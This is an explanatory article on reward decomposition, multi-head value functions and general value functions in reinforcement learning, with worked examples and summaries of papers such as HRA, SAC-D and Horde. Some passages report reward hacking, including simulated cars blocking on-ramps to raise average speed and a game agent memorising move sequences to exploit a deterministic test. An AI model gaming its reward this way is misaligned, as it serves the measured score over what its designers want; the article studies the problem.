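# Decomposed rewards, vector-valued value functions and general value functions in reinforcement learning agents

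## Reward, value and what it means to split them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which scores what just happened. Designers choose the reward so that the behaviour they want scores well, and the agent adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can over time.

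Most textbook treatments use a single reward number per step. In practice that number is often a sum. For example, a walking robot gains points for moving forward and loses them for using energy or falling over, but the learning algorithm receives only the total. Some agents instead receive the parts as a list, or vector, and learn a separate prediction for each one. Advocates of this design expect it to make an agent easier to interpret and edit, and harder to exploit.

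### The basic machinery

An agent stands at a fork in a path. Going left leads to a junction with two options: a risky one that gives 10 units of food and an electric shock scored at −3, and a safe one that gives 6 units of food and no shock. Going right leads to 5 units of food. All of the reward comes on the second step. Food and shock are the two reward components, or channels. With equal weights, the agent's reward is their sum, which is 7 for the risky option, 6 for the safe one and 5 for going right.

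The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's (2025) book-length overview of the field, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The fork uses $\gamma = 0.9$, which discounts later rewards more steeply, so a reward of 7 on the second step is worth 6.3 at the start.

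A value function is the expected return under a given policy, either from a state or from a state and a first action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The superscript $\pi$ matters because the value of an action in a given state depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Going left is worth 6.3 if the agent then takes the risky option, 5.4 if it takes the safe option, and 5.85 if it tosses a coin at the junction. Going right is worth 4.5 in every case, so the best policy is to go left and take the risky option.

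The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better an action does than the policy's average. Under the best policy, the fork has a value of 6.3 and going right has an advantage of −1.8.

An agent does not start out with these numbers. It estimates them from experience, usually by means of the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$$

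where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the agent currently puts the fork at 5 and the junction at 7. It goes left and receives nothing. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 7 − 5 = 1.3, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate for the fork rises to 5.13. The agent has corrected one guess partly by reference to another guess, a practice known as bootstrapping. It allows learning from single steps instead of whole episodes, at a price: as Murphy notes, the estimates can diverge when a neural network stores them.

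Some agents then simply take the action with the highest $Q$. Others, which have an actor-critic design, keep the policy in a network of its own (the actor, with parameters $\theta$) and use the value estimate (the critic) to train it. A basic version of the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the temporal-difference error is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, so the error of 1.3 above would make the agent more likely to go left. The error is used here as a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

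### Splitting the reward, the value estimate or the policy

A designer can split an agent at several points, and writers often use the same words for all of them.

Splitting the reward means recording its components, such as $(10, -3)$, where an ordinary environment would return only their sum, 7. This alone does not change how the agent learns. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the usual single reward as $f(\psi, c_1, \dots, c_k)$, where $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the components and $\psi$ specifies how to combine them. The function $f$ is called an aggregation rule or scalarization, and is most commonly a weighted sum.

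Many reward components are terms in sums that designers wrote by hand. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists nine for Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent lands a spacecraft: fuel penalties for two kinds of engine, a crash penalty, a landing bonus, and smaller rewards for things like staying upright and moving slowly. The simulator adds them up and by default exposes only the total. The reward for the video game Dota 2 has more than ten such terms, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues).

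A reward can also have one component per object. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), an agent collects fruit on a grid with ten possible fruit locations, and each location has its own reward. Components can also stand for bodily needs. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, model theirs on hunger, thirst and pain. In language model training, the components are scores for a response. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) analyses a reward made up of answer accuracy and correct formatting. Other systems take their scores from reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate attributes such as helpfulness.

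Splitting the value estimate means learning one value function per component. At the fork, under the best policy, left has component values of (9, −2.7) and right has (4.5, 0). Usually, one network learns these values with several outputs, called value heads. MacGlashan and colleagues' recipe, which fits most actor-critic methods, widens the critic to one output per component, trains each output on its own component by the ordinary rule, and adds the outputs together to update the policy. Recent systems are similar. The critic in *VaDar* (2026) can have one entry per subgoal on top of shared layers, and *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives a robot's critic one head for the task and one for the grasp.

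It is also possible to split a critic without splitting the reward, and this causes confusion. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that "factorisation" has more than one meaning in work on teams of agents. Popular methods such as VDN and QMIX break the critic network into pieces but typically train all of them on one global reward. Such a piece has no signal of its own to predict, so there is no ground for calling it the food part or the shock part. The claims examined below need value heads that each have a recorded component behind them. (General value functions relax a different requirement: the signal they predict need not be a reward at all.)

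Splitting the policy is a bigger step, because several controllers then each propose an action. At the junction, a controller with only a food reward recommends the risky option and one with only a shock penalty recommends the safe option, so the vote is tied. If the controllers report values instead, the risky option wins, because it is worth 4 more for food and only 3 less for shock. Russell and Zimdars (2003) use this approach in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each subagent has its own reward and sends its $Q$-values for every action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars argue that this has advantages over designs in which subagents recommend actions.

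An agent can also split its value function and its policy together. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), the critic is a weighted sum of basis value functions and the actor is a weighted sum of basis action generators, with the same weights for both. MacGlashan and colleagues use a simpler arrangement, training a single policy on the sum of many predictions.

### The value of a sum is the sum of the values

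All of this rests on one identity. Let the reward be a weighted sum of $m$ components, $R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$, and let $Q_i^\pi$ be the value function for component $i$ alone. Then, for a fixed policy $\pi$,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = w_1 Q_1^\pi(s,a) + w_2 Q_2^\pi(s,a) + \dots + w_m Q_m^\pi(s,a)$$

The proof takes four lines. Every expectation below is conditional on starting in $s$, taking action $a$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

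$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i w_i \sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes the definition of the reward. The second changes the order of the sums, which is valid with finitely many components, bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$. The third replaces the expectation of a sum with the sum of the expectations. This is valid even when the terms are correlated, as they are here because the big meal and the shock always arrive together. The last line applies the definition of $Q_i^\pi$. The components can be arbitrarily non-linear in the state, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, but they must combine linearly. At the fork, left has a value of 9 − 2.7 = 6.3 and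 right has a value of 4.5 + 0 = 4.5, as before.

There is a second route to the same result, and it makes the role of the policy plainer. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a whole policy as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The counts depend on the policy and the environment and on nothing else. Under the best policy the count for the risky option is 0.9, and multiplying it by 10 and by −3 gives the two component values. Keep the counts fixed and value is linear in reward. Change the policy and the counts change too: for the agent that goes left and tosses a coin, the component values of left are (7.2, −1.35).

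The component values are guaranteed to add up to the total value only if they are all computed for the same policy. One mistake is to learn each component's value under the policy that is best for that component and then add the results. After going left, the best food value is 9, from the risky option, and the best shock value is 0, from the safe one. These sum to 9, but no policy can achieve that, and the most an agent can get is 6.3. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the values add up for an agent that acts at random, and say that the sum of separately optimal values differs from the true optimal value.

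The other is to change the weights and treat the new total as a forecast. If the weight on shock doubles, the value of left becomes 9 − 5.4 = 3.6. That figure is exact for an agent that keeps taking the risky option, but it can't be used to predict what the agent would earn after learning a new policy for the new weights, a limitation that MacGlashan and colleagues state.

If the weighted sum of the heads equals the ordinary value, an agent that acts on that sum should behave like an ordinary agent, apart from errors in the estimates. Experiments roughly support this. In *Momba* (2026), a critic that learned each component separately matched one that learned the combined return. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a naive split did worse than the unsplit method, and that two changes to the training procedure closed the gap. Splitting the value therefore mostly produces the same behaviour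 while making more information visible. Any larger benefit has to come from someone reading the components, changing their weights, or combining them by some rule other than a weighted sum.

### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

Reward decomposition is claimed to aid interpretability because component values show why an agent prefers one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that swerves. Separate values might show whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle, which a single value cannot. A plausible bar chart of component values is weak evidence for this claim, since a network outputs a number for each head whether or not the number is accurate. The evidence is better if the learned components match the true component values of the agent's policy, which Juozapaitis and colleagues could check in a grid world small enough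 to solve exactly. It would be stronger still if people who saw the components predicted the agent's behaviour, or found its faults, more reliably than people who saw only the total.

Editability is the claim that designers can change an agent's priorities after training by changing the weights. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes developed the idea in a 2021 proposal. Vamplew and colleagues, who dispute that a single reward number is enough for general intelligence, hold that an agent that learns about every component can adapt "almost immediately" when its goals change. They mean agents that learn several policies, which matters because of the point about fixed policies. The claim holds if, with little or no extra training, the edited agent comes close to one trained from scratch on the new weights. A change in behaviour alone is weak evidence, because altering almost any number inside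 an agent will change what it does.

The third claim, robustness to exploitation, concerns reward hacking: raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. Skalse and colleagues made this precise. They call a measured (or proxy) reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

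In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward covers only the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the robot's reward, but lower under the owner's. If every randomised policy is allowed, two rewards can avoid this conflict only if one is constant or both rank all policies identically.

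Nearly every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, so hackability does not distinguish good designs from bad ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that it also doesn't determine whether the policy an agent learns will be beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable test, which is whether optimising the proxy yields less true reward than some baseline policy. In its traffic simulation, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. This earned less true reward than typical human driving.

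To provide evidence of robustness, an experiment would therefore have to train a split agent and a summed agent equally hard on the same flawed signals, and find that the split agent loses less of a true reward that neither receives. The "same signals" condition is easy to break. For example, if the split agent has a damage sensor that the summed agent lacks, any improvement may be due to the sensor.

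Whether separate reward channels help also depends on how the reward is flawed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues with three types of flaw: misweighting, where the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong weights; ontological errors, where it measures a poor proxy for what matters; and scope errors, where it measures the right thing over too narrow a range. Separate channels are clearly useful against misweighting because each weight can be adjusted. It is much less clear how they could help with a quantity that no channel measures.

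## Learning a separate value for each reward component

A value head learns by bootstrapping, as an ordinary value function does. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives one reward per component and arrives in state $s'$. Head $i$ then moves a small step towards a target $y_i$:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \eta\,[\,y_i - Q_i(s,a)\,], \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')$$

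Each target contains only that head's own reward. The difficulty is the next action, $a'$. In Q-learning, the standard method for agents with a single value function, $a'$ is the action with the highest value in $s'$. With several heads there may be several candidates, because the action that brings the most food may also bring the worst shock. Three rules are common:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{each head's own best action:} \quad & y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') \\
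\text{the best action for the sum:} \quad & y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^+), \quad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \textstyle\sum_j w_j Q_j(s',a') \\
\text{a random action:} \quad & y_i = r_i + \frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal{A}|} \textstyle\sum_{a'} Q_i(s',a')
\end{aligned}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call these egocentric, empathic and agnostic planning. Under all three, the agent adds up the heads and takes the action with the highest total. The rules differ in which policy the heads evaluate.

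Suppose the heads already have the right values for the junction, which are 10 for food and −3 for shock if the agent takes the risky option, and 6 and 0 if it takes the safe one. The agent goes left from the fork and receives no reward. If each head uses its own best action, the targets are the mismatched pair from before, 9 for food and 0 for shock. The other two rules give different targets from the same experience. The last three columns of the table show which way the agent then goes at the fork, for three amounts of food on the right-hand path.

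| Next action in the target | Value of left (food, shock) | Sum | Right pays 5 | Right pays 6.8 | Right pays 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head's own best | 9, 0 | 9 | left | left | left (wrong) |
| Best for the sum | 9, −2.7 | 6.3 | left | left | right |
| Random | 7.2, −1.35 | 5.85 | left | right (wrong) | right |

All three rules choose correctly when the right-hand path gives a reward of 5, so a designer who tested only that case would notice no problem. When the reward is 8, going right is worth 7.2 and is the better choice, but an agent using the first rule goes left for a 9 it cannot obtain. When the reward is 6.8, going right is worth 6.12. An agent using the random rule then goes right even though left is better, because its estimate for left assumes a random choice at the junction, which the agent would never make.

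### Bootstrapping from the best action for the sum

The second rule finds the best policy, and a short calculation shows why. Multiply each head's target by its weight and add them up:

$$\sum_i w_i y_i = \sum_i w_i r_i + \gamma \sum_i w_i Q_i(s',a^+) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\Sigma(s',a')$$

where $Q_\Sigma$ is the weighted sum of the heads. This is exactly the target that Q-learning would use for the summed reward. The sum of the heads therefore converges to the optimal value function whenever Q-learning does. For an agent that stores its values in a table, that means trying every action in every state again and again while the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof by Laroche and colleagues adds a condition that is easy to overlook, which is that every head must receive the full state. If the food head has no information about shocks, it can't work out which action is best for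 the sum.

Russell and Zimdars had reached the same policy in 2003 with a different algorithm, Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action), in which $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. In their Q-decomposition method, an arbitrator picks the action with the highest summed value across subagents. Each subagent therefore learns the value of the arbitrator's choices, and the agent as a whole becomes optimal. They also showed that the agent behaves suboptimally if the subagents run ordinary Q-learning, where each uses its own best action in the target.

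Sarsa's values include the effects of the random actions an agent takes to explore, so the heads can misstate what the finished agent will receive. Suppose the agent acts at random on one step in ten. At the junction it then takes the safe option 5% of the time, and the heads' values for left are 8.82 for food and −2.57 for shock, although the finished agent will always take the risky option and get 9 and −2.7. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less does not solve the problem. An explanation compares the chosen action with the rejected ones, and the agent has to keep trying the rejected ones to learn their values.

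They responded with an off-policy version, which lets the agent learn the values of one policy while following another. They took the update from an earlier method for teams of agents, treated each agent as a reward component, and called the result decomposed reward Q-learning. It uses the second rule above as its target.

The calculation above shows that the sum converges, but the convergence of the individual heads needs a separate proof. Standard proofs for Q-learning require each update to shrink the distance to the right answer by a fixed factor. Updates to the heads lack this property early in training, because a change in the shock head can change $a^+$, which shifts the food head's target. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the property appears after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, once the agent's best action in each state stops changing, every head is evaluating a fixed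 policy, which is a much easier problem. From then on, each head converges to its component's true value under the optimal policy. The theorem covers tables but not neural networks.

*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) introduced a wider family of algorithms based on the same rule. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, rewards range from 10 for a small pellet to 5,000 for a banana, which can make the values hard for a network to learn. The algorithms let each channel store its values on its own scale, such as a logarithmic one, and convert them back before adding them. The channels must share one discount factor, and they all bootstrap from the action with the highest summed value.

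Fatemi and Tavakoli also write that a single channel's value has no specific meaning, such as the expected return from that channel's rewards, until it is recombined with the others. This seems too strong, at least for channels on the ordinary scale. By the theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues, a head trained this way on food rewards converges to the food the agent will obtain under its optimal policy, though not to the most food it could obtain. The warning fits the middle of training better, when the agent's policy is still changing.

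Even accurate heads don't show which rewards occur together. For the agent that goes left and tosses a coin at the junction, the heads correctly give averages of 7.2 for food and −1.35 for shock, but not the fact that the big meal and the shock always arrive together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the joint distribution instead, which here is (9, −2.7) half the time and (5.4, 0) the other half. They also choose the next action using the sum, and they prove that the expected total converges to the optimal value. On Atari games, their agent outperformed one whose heads each used their own best action.

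### How agents with locally greedy heads get stuck

When each head uses its own best next action, the total contains $\sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$ instead of the correct $\max_{a'} \sum_i w_i Q_i(s',a')$. With positive weights, the first expression is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every head. The agent therefore overvalues states where the heads have different best actions, and it can choose actions that lead to those states.

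Imagine an agent standing where three corridors meet. At the end of each is a fruit worth 1, all at the same distance, and the agent can walk or stay where it is. If it stays, it can still reach any of the fruits, one step later than before. If it walks into one corridor, it gets closer to one fruit, and the other two are now two steps further behind schedule: one for the step it took and one for the step back. With a discount of 0.9, and leaving out a factor common to both options, the sums are

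$$\text{stay: } 3 \times 0.9 = 2.7, \qquad \text{move: } 1 + 2 \times 0.9^2 = 2.62$$

So the agent stays where it is. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it makes the same choice again, and it never leaves or earns any reward. The figure of 2.7 is an overestimate because the value from each of the three heads is computed as though the agent will move toward that head's fruit on the next step, but the agent can move toward only one.

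A smaller discount factor would free it. In general staying wins if $3\gamma > 1 + 2\gamma^2$, which rearranges to $(2\gamma - 1)(\gamma - 1) < 0$ and holds for every discount between 0.5 and 1. Most reinforcement learning uses discounts close to 1. Laroche and colleagues derive the same threshold for a small grid with three fruits, where the agent walks into a wall indefinitely. They call a state like this an attractor, and define it by the inequality

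$$\max_a \sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the apparent value of waiting one step, and the left-hand side is the apparent value of the best action available.

The situation resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good options, but the options don't have to be equal. Suppose one action yields 10 units of food, another yields 6 units of water, and either ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, waiting appears to be worth 0.9 × (10 + 6) = 14.4, so the agent waits. Random tie-breaking would not help, since there is no tie. Even without an action that keeps it still, the agent can wander among similar states without ever committing to a goal.

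A task has no attractors if no action is ever worse for any head than wasting a turn, as in scheduling problems where each head tracks the progress of one job. It also has none if every move can be undone, no reward is negative and the discount factor is at most $1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$. With four directions of movement, that limit is one third, at which a reward loses more than 99% of its value over five steps.

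Laroche and colleagues tested all three rules in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two randomly moving ghosts. Eating a fruit scores 1 and touching a ghost scores −10. With own-best-action heads and a discount of 0.9, Pac-Boy moved to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close, scoring little better than a simple linear baseline. The same rule produced near-optimal play with a discount of 0.4, as did the best-for-the-sum rule at 0.9. But when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the low discount made the values of distant fruits too small to detect. The best-for-the-sum rule did better even with noise of 100 times the variance. The fruit heads did not receive the full state, so the optimality theorem did not apply, but training still converged.

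Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same problem in a grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. Their own-best-action agent reached the cell next to the treasure and then pushed against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode before the agent could collect the gold elsewhere on the map. While the agent waited, the gold head's estimate still included collecting that gold later, and the treasure head's estimate still included the treasure, so waiting had a higher total estimated value than going for either one. Agents trained with the best-for-the-sum rule or with Sarsa found the optimal route, and their component values were very close to the true ones. In Lunar Lander, the other two methods learned to land consistently, while the own-best-action agent's policy got steadily worse.

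### Hybrid Reward Architecture and the case for easier targets

van Seijen and colleagues knew that their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) was not generally optimal. Their argument was that the optimal value function can be too complicated for a network to learn, and that a rougher one can produce better play if the network can learn it well. The value of a maze full of fruit depends on the position of every fruit and on the best order in which to collect them. The value of a single fruit depends on where it is and where the agent is.

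Laroche and colleagues isolated this effect in a supervised experiment. They computed exact values for a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits and trained identical networks to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. Some networks learned the optimal value, and others learned the sum of each fruit's own best value. Exact knowledge of the optimal value would have led to much better play than exact knowledge of the sum. With only 1,000 examples, however, the networks trained on the sum played better because they learned their target far more accurately. Networks learned even faster when they represented the sum as a vector, with one output per fruit. The advantage shrank sharply as the discount approached 1 and attractors appeared.

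HRA was first tested on the fruit-collecting task, on a 10 × 10 grid. Each episode placed five fruits among ten possible locations and lasted until the agent had eaten them all or taken 300 steps. The comparison was unusually well controlled because HRA and the baseline, a deep Q-network (DQN), used the same network, with ten heads feeding into a sum. HRA, which trained each head on the reward for fruit at one location, did clearly better than DQN, which trained the sum on the total reward.

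HRA also made better use of domain knowledge than DQN. Limiting each head's input to the agent's position and the state of that head's own fruit improved HRA but made DQN worse. Marking the states that could yield no further reward for a head brought another large gain, partly because each head's problem was now small enough to store its values in a table.

HRA did best on this task with the third rule, in which the heads value a random policy. A random walker is more likely to reach a nearby fruit than a distant one, so these values rise as the agent gets closer to food. The rule also can't produce attractors when rewards are positive, because waiting a step is worth $\gamma$ times the average value of the available actions, and the best action is always worth at least the average. Critics of HRA usually describe the own-best-action version, which the paper presents first, but van Seijen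 and colleagues got their strongest results with the random-policy version.

The researchers reported Ms. Pac-Man scores for games that always begin the same way (fixed start) and for games that begin at a random point in a recorded human game (random start).

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
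| A3C, with the same object maps as HRA | 2,423 | 589 |

For Ms. Pac-Man, HRA learned close to 1,800 general value functions, one for each position it discovered across the game's four mazes. Each function estimates how readily Ms. Pac-Man would reach that position by moving at random. To value a pellet, the agent multiplies the output of the function for the pellet's position by the points the pellet is worth. The full game has around $10^{77}$ possible states, but each function covers only about 1,000, few enough to store in a table.

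The researchers supplied a lot of knowledge by hand. They extracted the positions of Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts, the fruit and the pellets from the screen, gave each object its own reward, and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. They set the multiplier for each type of object, rescaled the point-scoring heads so that the ghost penalties wouldn't outweigh them, and added two heads that encouraged exploration.

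A3C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, improved very little when it received the object maps, so the maps alone do not explain the decomposed agent's Ms. Pac-Man scores. But A3C had neither the ghost penalty nor the built-in link between an object's position and its value. The scores therefore show what a decomposed agent can do with expert help, and the fruit task is better evidence for decomposition itself.

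van Seijen and colleagues also reported a score of 999,990, the highest the game can display, against a human record of 266,330. This came from an extra head that memorised action sequences. Whenever the agent finished a level without losing a life, the head stored every move, and when the same level came up again it gave those moves a very high value. The trick works because the game is deterministic from a fixed start, so the same moves always have the same result. The researchers said that this head does not generalise and that it exploits a weakness in the fixed-start test.

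### Adding value heads to an actor-critic agent

The methods so far pick the best action by comparing all of them, which is impractical when actions are continuous, such as motor torques. In an actor-critic agent, a separate policy network chooses the next action $a'$. Every head uses the same $a'$, so all the heads evaluate the same policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues applied their method to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, and called the result SAC-D. SAC gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which stops the policy from settling too early. SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward component, and its critic has a separate output for each component.

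The naive version did worse than SAC for two reasons, one of which was how it handled overestimation. Value estimates tend to be too high because the policy favors actions that the critic has overrated, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. The naive version took the lower estimate separately for each component. Suppose one critic estimates 9 for food and −4 for shock, a total of 5, and the other estimates 7 and −1, a total of 6. Taking the minimum of each component gives 7 and −4, a total of 3, which is lower than either critic's total. The fix is to use all the components from the critic with the lower total, here 9 and −4.

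The other cause was interference between the heads, which share most of the network. A change that improves one head can make another worse, and a head with very large errors can dominate training. MacGlashan and colleagues adopted conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which combines the heads' gradients to help whichever head would benefit least as much as possible, rather than averaging them. In practice, it gave the least weight to the heads with the largest errors.

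The researchers compared the versions on eight simulated control tasks, running each version ten times with settings published for SAC. SAC-D with both repairs slightly outscored SAC overall, though its results varied more. On most tasks the two differed little. The exception was an obstacle course for a two-legged robot, where SAC-D with CAGrad did significantly better, possibly because learning several predictions improved the shared layers. They did not make strong claims about when to expect such a gain.

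The second repair matters on the four-legged Ant robot, where SAC-D with only the first did much worse than SAC. Ant episodes rarely end early, even with an untrained policy, so the agent has few early endings to learn from. When one occurs, every component's future reward drops to zero at once and the heads make huge errors. A single critic is probably affected less because the components partly cancel out in the total, with the penalty for movement offsetting the reward for moving forward. Most of the gap between SAC-D and SAC disappeared on a version of the task that never ended early.

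The repairs also slow training. On the obstacle course, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26. The main drawback of obtaining the extra information is therefore the added computing time, and the loss in final policy quality is a much smaller one.

### Curiosity and game reward on separate time scales

Separate heads also allow each component to have its own discount. A well-known example is Random Network Distillation, an exploration method that Burda, Edwards and colleagues published in 2018 for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that moves at random almost never scores. The agent earns a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar screens. The bonus is based on the error of a network trained to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions become accurate for screens the agent has often visited, so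 the error is larger for unfamiliar ones.

The critic has one head for the game's score, with a discount of 0.999, and another for curiosity, with a discount of 0.99. The score head counts only rewards from the current game. If it included later games, the agent could learn to collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat the process. The curiosity head also counts rewards from later games, because otherwise dying would cut off all future curiosity reward and the agent would avoid risky places it has yet to explore. A critic that learned only the sum of the two rewards would have to use the same discount and the same rule for the end of a game for both.

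The calculation showing that the best-for-the-sum rule is optimal takes a single $\gamma$ outside the sum, so it fails when the components have different discounts. An actor-critic agent can still use different discounts. Each head estimates the current policy's value under its own discount, and the agent improves the policy using the sum of the two advantages.

### Changing the weights during robot training

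Because the heads' predictions do not include the weights, a designer can change the weights during training without changing what any head predicts. A critic trained on the weighted total would have to relearn its values after every change. Some roboticists use this to teach a skill in stages, giving more weight to some components early on and to others later.

*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to adjust the weights of the reward components during training. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a library of formulas for setting the weights. For example, one formula gives more weight to components with high returns, and another to those improving fastest. Every 100 rounds of training, GPT-4o received a report on each component and chose a formula. The agent then updated its policy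 using $\sum_i w_i A_i$, the weighted sum of the components' advantages.

On six simulated tasks, including walking, flying a quadcopter and manipulating objects with a robotic hand, the system earned on average 6.48% more reward than PPO, a standard algorithm trained on the summed reward. Without an additional reward component, which the language model also wrote, the average gain in the published scores falls to about 4.3%.

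Performance depended heavily on the choice of schedule. When Huang and colleagues picked formulas from the library at random, the agent did worse than PPO on three of the six tasks. An earlier system with a single hand-written formula did worse than PPO on two. Huang and colleagues did not test a split critic with constant weights, so it's unclear from their results how much of the improvement, if any, came from the separate heads.

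## General value functions: predicting signals other than reward

Every value head described so far predicts part of an agent's reward, but the learning rule can add up any number that arrives at each step. The same method can therefore predict the readings of a light sensor, the power a motor will use or the number of moves left in a game. Such a prediction is called a general value function (GVF), and the signal it adds up is called its cumulant.

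### Cumulant, discount and policy

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, gave the definition that later work builds on. The designer of a GVF chooses a cumulant $c$, a discount $\gamma$ that may vary from state to state, and a policy $\pi$. Its value in state $s$ is

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,c_t + \gamma(s_{t+1})\,c_{t+1} + \gamma(s_{t+1})\,\gamma(s_{t+2})\,c_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\,\big]$$

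With reward as the cumulant, a constant discount and the agent's own policy, this is the ordinary value function.

Suppose a robot acts ten times a second, and its designer wants to predict its total bumper contact over the next second or so. The cumulant is 1 on every step when the bumper touches something and 0 otherwise. A discount of 0.9 gives a time scale of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, or one second. The policy is to drive forward until something blocks the way and then back off. If following this policy would bring the bumper into contact on the fifth, sixth and seventh steps from now, the correct prediction is 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ = 1.78. The prediction rises as the robot nears the obstacle, and reaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 just before contact. For the policy of stopping immediately, the prediction is 0. The robot can learn both predictions, although it can follow only one policy at a time.

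The discount also works as a stopping rule. Sutton and colleagues treat $1 - \gamma(s)$ as the probability that the prediction ends when the agent arrives in state $s$, though the robot itself keeps going. If the cumulant is 1 on every step, and the discount is 1 until a proximity sensor passes some threshold and 0 after that, the GVF predicts how many steps remain before the robot reaches an obstacle. The original definition also has a terminal reward $z(s)$, which the agent adds when the prediction ends. This is equivalent to adding $(1 - \gamma(s))\,z(s)$ to the cumulant on arrival in $s$.

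A GVF can be defined without an agent. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) defines GVFs for any process that moves randomly between states, with no actions or rewards, and uses them to predict how long equipment will last and how it is likely to fail.

The value heads in the previous section are GVFs whose cumulants are reward components. A large collection of GVFs usually doesn't decompose a single value function, because values for different policies don't generally sum to the value of any one policy. Each GVF still has a clear test of accuracy, which is to follow its policy, add up the signal and compare the result with the prediction.

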